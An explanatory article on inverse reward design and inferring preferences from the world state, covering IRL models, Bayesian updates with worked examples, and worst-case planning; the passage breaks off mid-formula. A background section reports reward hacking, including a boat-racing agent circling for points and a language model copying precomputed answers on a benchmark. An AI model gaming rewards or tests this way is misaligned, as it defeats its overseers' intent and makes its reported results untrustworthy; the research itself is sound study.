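# Inverse reward design and inferring preferences from the state of the world

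## Background: rewards and inferring them from behaviour

Inverse reward design (IRD) and inferring preferences from the state of the world are two methods of reward learning, the area of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can estimate a person's goals from evidence. Most reward learning relies on watching people act or asking them to compare options. IRD instead starts from a goal that somebody has written down and treats it as evidence of the goal they had in mind. Inference from the state of the world uses the condition in which people have left their surroundings. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced IRD in 2017 and the second method in 2019, illustrating each with an example about a robot and its user, Alice.

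*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to travel to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to some lava and drives into it, because Alice never thought of lava and left it out of the reward.

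*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot in a room with a breakable vase on the floor. Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it should not break anything. However, she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still unbroken. Relatively few ways of moving around would have left it intact, so the robot can infer that Alice was being careful not to break it.

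### States, features and rewards

Both stories can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole), a set of actions, a time horizon $T$ and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Its dynamics, $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may depend on how much time is left. Following a policy produces a path, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, which most papers call a trajectory. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

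A real environment has too many states for designers to write a separate reward for each one. Instead, they measure a few features $f(s)$, such as the terrain underfoot or the number of broken vases, and give each feature a weight. The reward is then linear, $r(s) = w \cdot f(s)$, and the reward of a whole path is $w \cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along the way. In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weights of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A path to the target over four cells of dirt and one of grass has a reward of 0.4 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Lava has no weight. If the software sets the missing weight to zero, a cell of lava gets a higher reward than a cell of grass, so omitting a weight can do as much harm as choosing a wrong one.

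Linearity is a real restriction because it requires suitable features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wants.

### How a written reward goes wrong

The function that Alice writes down is the proxy reward. The true reward expresses what she wants, and she knows it at most implicitly. She could not list its weights, though she would recognise driving into lava as a mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways the gap between the two rewards causes trouble.

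A side effect is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its task and that its reward function leaves out. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. Alice could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but she would also have to anticipate the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Inferring preferences from the state of the world builds on this idea.

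Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Language models do similar things. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that offered shortcuts, and recorded exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In one run, a model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them.

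*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Suppose a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. But if the agent can randomise its actions freely, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value.

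The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends only on whether a harmful change of policy exists, not on how likely an agent is to make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, under which an agent is reward hacking when optimising a proxy leaves it with less true reward than an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, would get. Under either definition, Alice is unlikely to write a reward that a capable agent can safely maximise as written, so the alternative is to estimate the true reward.

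### Learning from choices

The oldest way to estimate a reward is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and searches for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of inferring a reward from observed, optimal behaviour, either to teach a machine a skill or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

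People do not behave optimally, so IRL needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one describes a person as Boltzmann-rational. Given options $c$ with rewards $r(c)$, she chooses with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to picking the best option every time. If two options differ by one unit of reward, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ does so 95% of the time. When $\beta$ is positive, she makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses.

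There are decent reasons for using the Boltzmann formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it from the assumption that the average reward of a person's choices is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best available. The formula gives the most random distribution that satisfies this condition, and a wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites another justification, based on the energy people must spend to find out which option is best, but argues for richer models of how people reason.

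The formula's main weakness is that it treats every error as noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, illustrate this with Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Most people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, judge that she is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No value of $\beta$ predicts such a majority, because the formula always gives the better option at least half the probability. A learner that uses the formula will therefore infer that the popular answer is the better one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward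 from what they do. The formula is nevertheless still the standard choice, including for training language models on human comparisons.

### From single choices to whole paths

Alice's walk across a room involves many choices, and each affects the ones that follow. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, extends the Boltzmann idea to such sequences. Its calculation runs backwards from the horizon, where the value of a final state is simply its reward:

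$$Q_t(s,a) = w \cdot f(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s, a\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a).$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the reward of the present state plus the expected value of whatever comes after action $a$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that expectation, an average over the possible next states $s'$ weighted by the dynamics. $V_t(s)$ is the soft value of the state. An ordinary planner would take the largest $Q$ at this point, and the logarithm gives a smoothed version of that maximum. Two actions worth 5 and 1 give a soft value of 5.02; two actions worth 5 each give 5.69, with the extra 0.69 reflecting a second good way to go. The policy is

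$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big),$$

which is the Boltzmann formula with $Q$ as the reward. There is no separate $\beta$, since multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect. Some papers, among them *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), use the $Q$ of an optimal planner instead. Their model describes a person who may slip now but plans as if she will never slip again.

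The name comes from a derivation that Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in full in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many policies produce the same average feature totals as the person's demonstrations. The derivation selects the one with the greatest causal entropy, meaning that its actions are as random as possible given the state at each moment. The multipliers that enforce the match of features then act as the reward weights $w$. An algorithm finds them by repeatedly computing the policy for the current weights, comparing its expected features with the person's, and shifting the weights by the difference. If the modelled Alice crosses more grass than the real one, the weight on grass goes down.

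The probability of a complete path multiplies the person's choices by the world's responses:

$$p(\tau \mid w) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, w)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

When nothing in the world is random, this reduces to the older maximum entropy model, in which a possible path $\tau$ has probability proportional to $\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))$. Gleave and Toyer show that extending the older model to a random world by just multiplying in the transition probabilities makes it predict too much risk-taking. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 5, while a shortcut gives a reward of 10 with a chance of 1% and otherwise nothing. The extended model predicts that a person takes the shortcut about 60% of the time, because it treats good luck as something she can choose. The causal version uses the shortcut's expected reward of 0.1 and predicts less than 1%.

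### Updating a belief about the reward

These models run from a reward to behaviour. Bayes' rule reverses the direction. For evidence $e$ and candidate weights $w$,

$$P(w \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid w)\, P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(e \mid w')\, P(w')}.$$

The prior $P(w)$ is the belief before the evidence, the likelihood $P(e \mid w)$ is the probability of the evidence if $w$ were true, and the posterior $P(w \mid e)$ is the belief afterwards.

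Suppose Alice can cross the room by going straight through the vase or around it, and the detour lowers her reward by 1. Under one hypothesis, she doesn't care about the vase, so the direct route is better by 1. Under the other, breaking the vase lowers her reward by 4, so the detour is better by 3. With $\beta = 1$, a robot that initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely and then sees her take the detour updates its beliefs as follows.

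| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the detour | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cares about the vase | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.476 | 0.78 |
| Alice does not mind | 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.22 |

A second detour, if she chooses it independently of the first, raises the robot's belief that she cares to 93%. The result also depends on the prior. If the robot had started with only a 10% belief that she cares, one detour would have raised it to 28%.

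IRL programs often report only the weights that make the evidence most probable, instead of the full posterior distribution. Bayesian IRL keeps the whole distribution, which is useful when a robot needs to estimate its uncertainty. However, Gleave and Toyer found in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

### Other kinds of evidence

The evidence $e$ in Bayes' rule can be a state of the world as well as an action. Suppose the robot arrives after Alice has left and finds the vase intact. If there are only these two routes and the vase always breaks when stepped on, she must have walked around it. The likelihoods are again 0.953 and 0.269, so the robot's posterior is 78% even though it never saw her move. In a larger room, many paths would leave the vase intact, and the likelihood of the state would be the sum of their probabilities.

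The evidence can also be the list of weights Alice typed. Its likelihood depends on how well a robot following that list would behave, judged by her true reward, in the lava-free setting she had in mind.

Jeon and colleagues describe all three cases, with some adjustment for the observed state, as a person choosing more or less rationally from a set of options, each of which corresponds to one or more paths. A demonstration is a choice among paths, and a proxy reward is a choice among the rewards the person could have written. The prior and Bayes' rule stay the same in all three cases, but the observation model, the assumed $P(e \mid w)$, changes, and someone has to supply it. That often means guessing which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

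## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence of the intended one

IRD inverts the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had already formalised. In that problem, a designer chooses a reward for an agent to maximise but judges the agent by a separate function. The two can differ for good reasons. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but hunger and curiosity guide its behaviour from hour to hour. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the idea to artificial agents. They show that a designer can benefit from giving an agent with limited abilities goals that differ from her own. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead might reach a distant target sooner if it were also rewarded for each new place it visited.

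Researchers still use this formulation. *RDA* (2026) extends it to designers who give an instruction, such as a text or a video, and have a system produce a reward that leads an agent to carry out that instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the formulation by assuming that the designer, not the agent, has limited abilities, so the written reward may differ from the true one by mistake.

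### The formal definition

A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward $r^*$;
- a world model $\tilde M$, which is an MDP without its reward and describes the training environment, where the designer expects the robot to work;
- a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards that she could write;
- an agent model $\pi(\tau \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$, the probability that the robot follows path $\tau$ when it has the proxy $\tilde r$.

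The designer looks for the proxy that makes this robot collect as much true reward as possible in $\tilde M$. An IRD problem replaces $r^*$ in the list with the proxy she wrote and a space $\mathcal R$ of rewards that might be the true one. The robot has to recover $r^*$, or at least compute a posterior distribution over $\mathcal R$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the training environment. They do not assume that the proxy resembles the true reward, or that it produces good behaviour in other environments.

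Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a proxy is worth asking for even if the robot will not maximise it, because people often find it hard to show a robot what they want. Nobody can demonstrate a task on a seven-jointed arm by controlling its motors directly. Even a direct order can be hard to interpret. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear reward makes the middle action strictly the best, so a robot ordered to take it will find no reward that explains the order well. A proxy avoids this difficulty because the behaviour it produces is best for at least one reward, the proxy itself.

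### The observation model

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice writes and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. Let $\bar f(\tilde w)$ be the average feature totals of the paths that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$. The likelihood of the proxy is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \bar f(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \bar f(\tilde w')\big)\, d\tilde w'.$$

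This is the Boltzmann formula with proxies as the options, so $\beta$ now measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The proxy weights determine what the robot does, and the true weights determine how much that behaviour is worth. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \bar f(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the agent with the maximum entropy distribution, in which a path has probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w \cdot f(\tau))$. Their paper and Hadfield-Menell's thesis both print $w$ here instead of $\tilde w$, which appears to be a misprint. If the true weights determined the robot's behaviour, it would behave the same way whatever Alice wrote, so her proxy would carry no information.

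### A worked example

Suppose the training environment offers two routes to the target, one over two cells of grass and the other over four cells of dirt. Alice's proxy makes the robot take the dirt route. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the robot always takes the best route according to its proxy, and that half of the proxies Alice could choose lead to each route. With $\beta = 1$, consider two hypotheses about her true weights.

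If dirt has a weight of −1 and grass a weight of −3, the dirt route has a total reward of −4 and the grass route −6. The likelihood that Alice writes a proxy leading to the dirt route is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-6}) = 0.88$. If both terrains have a weight of −1, the grass route's total rises to −2 and the likelihood falls to $e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-2}) = 0.12$. A robot that initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely is now 88% sure that Alice dislikes grass more than dirt.

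The numerator is $e^{-4}$ in both cases, so only the normalising constant differs, which measures how well Alice could have done with the other proxies. If both terrains were equally bad, she would have chosen a route worth −4 over one worth −2, which a competent designer rarely does.

For the same reason, the result depends on which proxies the robot thinks Alice could have written. If three quarters of those proxies led to the dirt route, writing one that did would be weaker evidence, and the posterior would be 77% instead of 88%.

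The example can be extended with lava, whose true weight is either 0 or −6. No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the constant.

| Dirt | Grass | Lava | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −3 | −6 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
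| −1 | −1 | −6 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava. It began with even odds on the two lava weights and still has them. If it had begun with a 10% belief that lava is harmful, that belief would still be 10%. IRD therefore only stops the robot from treating Alice's missing weight as a sign that lava is harmless. The robot also needs a cautious planner to avoid lava.

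In this small example, the robot cannot learn that Alice wants it to reach the target, just as it cannot learn about lava. Both routes end at the target, so the target's weight adds the same amount to each and cancels out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a fixed amount to the features of every path leaves the posterior unchanged. To learn this preference, the robot would need a training environment in which some proxies make it miss the target.

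### Computing the normalising constant

The example has only two routes to compare. In general, $\tilde Z(w)$ sums over every proxy that Alice could have written, and for each term the robot must solve a planning problem to find how it would behave under that proxy. With 20 features and ten possible values for each weight, there are $10^{20}$ proxies. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, because the sum is too long and each of its terms is hard to compute.

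Because the robot's behaviour under a proxy does not depend on the true reward, the robot can save computation by planning once for each proxy and then scoring the resulting behaviour under any number of candidate rewards. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) do this by storing sample paths for each proxy.

The first approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

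$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot f_w\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot f_i\big).$$

Here $f_i$ stands for the feature totals that the robot obtains by optimising $w_i$, and $f_w$ for those it obtains by optimising the candidate $w$. Including the candidate improved the results. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under $w$ than the one that optimises it. Including the candidate requires solving one extra planning problem for each candidate.

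The 2017 paper prints the first term as $w \cdot f_w$, without the exponential or the $\beta$, but the thesis has the correct form. With the paper's formula, the first term in the worked example would be −4 under the first hypothesis and −2 under the second. A sample of one proxy for each route would add only 0.02 or 0.15, so the constant and the probability would be negative under both hypotheses.

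The second approximation sums over paths instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \bar f(\tilde w)\big)}{\Big(\int \exp\big(w \cdot f(\tau)\big)\, d\tau\Big)^{\beta}}\, P(w).$$

This is the posterior that maximum entropy IRL would give after $\beta$ demonstrations, each with the feature totals $\bar f(\tilde w)$. The robot plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from her, and runs IRL on them. The better it assumes she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts.

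With $\beta = 1$, both formulas give the same answers in the worked example, but they can differ a lot when $\beta$ is larger. Under a third hypothesis, dirt has a weight of −1 and grass −2, so both routes are worth −4 and Alice has no preference between them. With $\beta = 10$, the exact model gives odds of 2 to 1 for the hypothesis that she dislikes grass (−1, −3) over this one, because an indifferent Alice would write a dirt-route proxy half the time, however skilled she is. The approximation gives odds of about 288 to 1, because it in effect treats the proxy as ten separate demonstrations, and an indifferent person would be very unlikely to choose the dirt route in all ten. A robot that uses the approximation can therefore become much surer than one written reward justifies.

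### The parallel with language

People interpret sentences in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. They reason that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning, which linguists study as part of pragmatics.

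In recent Bayesian models of pragmatics, a speaker chooses her words for their effect on an imaginary listener who takes them literally. A more sophisticated listener works out what she probably meant by asking why she chose those words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the literal listener to a robot that simply maximises its proxy, and the speaker to Alice, who chooses the proxy for its effect on that robot. A robot that runs IRD is the sophisticated listener. The alternatives matter in both cases. "Some" suggests "not all" because the speaker could have said "all", and a proxy that leads the robot over dirt suggests a dislike of grass because Alice could have written one that leads it over grass.

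The parallel is limited, though, because the IRD model does not allow an inference that a human assistant would make. If Alice told a human assistant to take the dirt path and keep out of the lava, the assistant would conclude that she had thought about lava and considered it dangerous, even if there was none in sight.

### When the designer meant what she wrote

Suppose Alice does remember lava and gives it a weight of −6 in her proxy. In a training environment without lava, the robot behaves as it would without that weight. The proxy's likelihood under every hypothesis is therefore unchanged, and so is the posterior. A robot that followed the proxy literally would avoid lava, but one that runs IRD still has only its prior about lava.

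This follows from the central assumption of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that rewards with similar training behaviour should be equally likely, "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". This assumption is sensible when a weight of zero is an oversight, but it discards information when the weight is deliberate. Penalising longer rewards, as some models of language penalise longer sentences, would not help, because mentioning lava would take the same extra effort whatever Alice thought of it. The mention can count as evidence only if Alice, as modelled, can care about environments beyond the training one.

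Mindermann and colleagues point out that, because only the behaviour matters, Alice can choose among simple linear proxies while the robot infers a far more complicated true reward. In one of their experiments, with simulated designers, the true reward had hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

Mindermann and colleagues give an example of what IRD leaves out. Alice wants an assistant to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She first gives price a weight of −1, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a weight of −5 for each stop, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. IRD can infer that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, but not whether she would rather have a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one, because she never had to make that choice when writing her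 proxy. Mindermann and colleagues propose asking her to choose between two proxies that lead to those two flights.

Alice could also write a reward for a second environment, one that does contain lava. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate proxy for each environment and multiply the likelihoods:

$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ proxies}) \propto P(\tilde w_1 \mid w, \tilde M_1) \times \cdots \times P(\tilde w_N \mid w, \tilde M_N) \times P(w).$$

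Suppose the second environment offers a route over one cell of lava and another over four cells of dirt, and Alice's second proxy leads the robot over the dirt. If lava has a true weight of −6, the likelihood of her choosing this proxy is 0.88. If the weight is 0, the likelihood is only 0.018, because she would have passed up a harmless shortcut. The robot's belief that lava is harmful rises from 50% to 98%.

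Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if Alice designs each proxy from scratch, based on what she wants. Ratner and colleagues call this assumption a reasonable simplification, but designers do reuse their work. If Alice copied her first proxy into a second, very similar environment, the formula would raise the robot's belief that she dislikes grass from 88% to 98%, even though the copy provides almost no new evidence.

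### Designers with systematic errors

The observation model assumes that Alice's errors are random and that she makes the more harmful ones less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may have systematic biases. For example, if Alice checks only whether the robot reaches the target, not its route, her proxy contains no information about grass or dirt. The robot still becomes 88% sure that she dislikes grass. More proxies from her could make the robot more confident without making it more likely to be right.

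The assumption is most believable when designers test their rewards. Mindermann and colleagues say that designers normally watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and try again until the behaviour looks right. After several rounds, a proxy probably produces good behaviour in the training environment, at least in the respects the designer was watching.

Some evidence that IRD helps comes from a study of 30 people. Ratner and colleagues asked them to set reward weights with sliders for five grid worlds, and tested the results on 100 new maps. Hadfield-Menell reports that when participants wrote one reward for all five worlds, a robot did better by treating it as evidence and maximising the average reward under the posterior than by following it literally. But the researchers had shown participants the desired path and asked for a reward that would reproduce it. The study shows that IRD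 can help when designers know what good training behaviour looks like, but it did not test designers who are wrong about that.

### Designers with a mistaken picture of the robot

Alice can also be wrong about how the robot will respond to her reward. Suppose she thinks it plans only one step ahead, so she puts a bonus on each dirt cell to lure it along the path. If it plans further ahead, it may circle on the dirt collecting bonuses. A robot that simulated her proxy reward with its real planner would infer that she wanted this circling. To interpret her reward correctly, it would have to simulate the short-sighted robot she had in mind.

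Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, base a theoretical objection on mistakes of this kind. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user confuses the switches, so any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the unsafe one. They conclude that there may be no single true reward that suits both the user's model of the world and the robot's, and that this rules out methods such as IRD.

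That conclusion depends on what the user can reward. In the formal model, rewards are given for actions, and the robot takes no action once it reaches an end state, so she can reward it only for pressing a switch. If she could reward the safe state itself, as the linear reward $r(s) = w \cdot f(s)$ allows, the same reward would work whichever switch led there.

The example does expose a serious practical problem, because the robot has to know Alice's false beliefs about the switches. Suppose she has rewarded the wrong switch, $\beta = 1$, and the robot initially thinks it equally likely that she values the safe state 3 units more than the unsafe one or 3 units less. If it simulates her proxy with the real switches, it ends up in the unsafe state and becomes 95% sure that she wants that state. If it simulates the proxy with the switches as she imagines them, it becomes 95% sure that she wants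 the safe state. IRD's definition uses the second simulation, since $\tilde M$ and $\pi$ describe what the designer expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method also requires knowing the designer's false beliefs, and they assume that other methods can supply this knowledge.

They also compared their method, which asks the user whether to avoid or visit particular states, with a version of IRD in five kinds of grid world. The IRD policies violated about one to six of the user's expectations on average, depending on the type and size of the grid. However, this version did not compute a posterior. It rewarded the states that every optimal policy for the written reward visits and penalised those that none visits, so the result is only weak evidence against IRD as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it.

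*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a more general result that supports part of the objection. For some tasks, a designer can find a suitable reward in each of several environments separately, but no single reward works in all of them. So IRD's assumption that one reward function expresses what Alice wants, both in training and afterwards, can be false. It is more likely to hold when she cares about outcomes, such as whether the vase is whole, than when she cares about how the robot behaves.

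A robot can still learn from a mistaken instruction if it understands the mistake. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the leaves, not knowing that the robot can't climb. By working out what the user expected the plan to achieve, the robot can guess that she may want the good leaves from the top of the cupboard. It still has to ask whether she also cares about the ladder.

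### Environments the designer did not foresee

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes an assumption that seems to contradict IRD. It assumes that a proxy $\hat r$ is independent of the environment $\rho^*$ given the true reward $r^*$ ($\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$). The paper explains that the designer settles the reward before the agent learns about its environment. In IRD, the proxy depends on both the environment and the true reward, and the robot uses that dependence to interpret the proxy.

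But the two assumptions concern different environments. IRD's assumption is about the training environment Alice had in mind, while Marklund and colleagues' is about the environment where the agent ends up. Alice's written reward depends on the lawns and paths she pictured, but it is unrelated to a lava field she never imagined, except through what her true reward implies for both. Both assumptions can therefore hold when she did not anticipate the agent's surroundings at all. If she had studied those surroundings and adjusted her written reward to them, the independence assumption would fail.

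Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. IRD cannot supply the missing information, because any reward the robot computes from Alice's proxy and the training environment will contain no more information about her true reward than her choice of proxy did.

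How far this applies to IRD depends on how complicated people's preferences are. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of any other. IRD's linear rewards are the opposite extreme, because a few weights determine the value of every path, and a few well-chosen training environments could reveal those weights. The closer real preferences are to the proof's assumption, the more often a robot will meet things like lava, for which it has only its prior. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep updating the reward as they work, using the designer's feedback, her answers to their questions and what the environment reveals about her wishes.

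## How a robot can act on an uncertain reward

IRD gives Alice's robot a posterior over her true weights, but the robot still has to choose a route. Under this posterior, lava might be harmless or harmful, because her proxy is no evidence either way. Whether the robot drives into the lava depends on how it uses the posterior to plan.

### Why expected reward is not enough

The usual way to act under uncertainty is to pick the path with the highest expected reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this throws away the uncertainty that the robot has just worked to compute. With linear rewards,

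$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w \cdot f(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot f(\tau).$$

The left side is the reward of path $\tau$ averaged over the posterior, and the right side is its reward under the mean weights. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore behaves as if it were certain of the mean weights, however widely the posterior is spread around them.

In the running example, dirt has a weight of −1, and lava is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or −6. On a new map, the robot can reach the target by a shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of lava, or by a detour over six cells of dirt. The shortcut is worth −2 if lava is harmless and −8 if it is harmful, so its expected reward is −5. The detour is worth −6 either way. The robot therefore takes the shortcut. It would take the detour only if it put the probability that lava is harmful above two thirds.

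If the numbers are right, this is a reasonable gamble, because a cell of harmful lava is only as bad for Alice as six cells of dirt. But somebody guessed the numbers. If the hypotheses had included a lava weight of −600, giving it a probability of 1% would have been enough to make even this robot go around. Cautious planning partly protects the robot against a prior that gives too little weight to disasters.

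### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the posterior and choose the path that does best under whichever sample is worst for it:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \min_i\; w_i \cdot f(\tau).$$

The shortcut now scores −8 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the detour. It does so no matter how unlikely the harmful weight is, as long as at least one sample contains it.

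They also tried taking the worst case separately at each time step:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \sum_t \min_i\; w_i \cdot f(s_t).$$

Taking the worst case at each time step is more pessimistic than taking it over the whole path, because a different sample can be the worst one at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and the robot knows that exactly one of the two is harmful, with a weight of −6, but not which. The worst case for the whole path is −6. The worst cases at each step add up to −12, which is impossible under either hypothesis.

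Even so, the per-step rule was substantially more robust in their trials. They suspect this is because of sampling. The whole-path rule can recognise a path as dangerous only if a single sample contains the worst weight for every terrain on it. If three unfamiliar terrains each have an independent one-half probability of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five samples has all three harmful is 49%. The per-step rule only needs each terrain to be harmful in at least one sample, and the chance of that is 91%. The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because it assigns each state a fixed reward that an ordinary planner can use.

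### Worst compared with what?

Moving the zero point of a feature changes what the robot does under worst-case planning, even though that zero point is usually arbitrary. Planning with expected reward does not have this problem. The table shows the two routes with their original features, and then with one route's features subtracted from both.

| Subtracted from both routes | Shortcut if lava is harmless / harmful | Detour if lava is harmless / harmful | Worst-case choice |
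|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 / −8 | −6 / −6 | Detour |
| The detour | +4 / −2 | 0 / 0 | Detour |
| The shortcut | 0 / 0 | −4 / +2 | Shortcut |

Alice's preferences are the same in every row, and so is the gap between the routes under each hypothesis. But the subtraction shifts the two hypotheses by different amounts, which changes which one looks worst. The reference route always scores zero, so the robot leaves it only for a route that is better under every sample.

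The robot needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. One sets the features of the starting state to zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another subtracts the average features of the behaviour that the proxy reward produces in the training environment, so the robot falls back on what it would have done there. In the lava example, both lead the robot to take the detour as long as it starts on dirt, because neither reference point contains any lava.

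The remaining option subtracts, for each sample $w_i$, the quantity

$$c_i = \ln \int \exp\big(w_i \cdot f(\tau)\big)\, d\tau,$$

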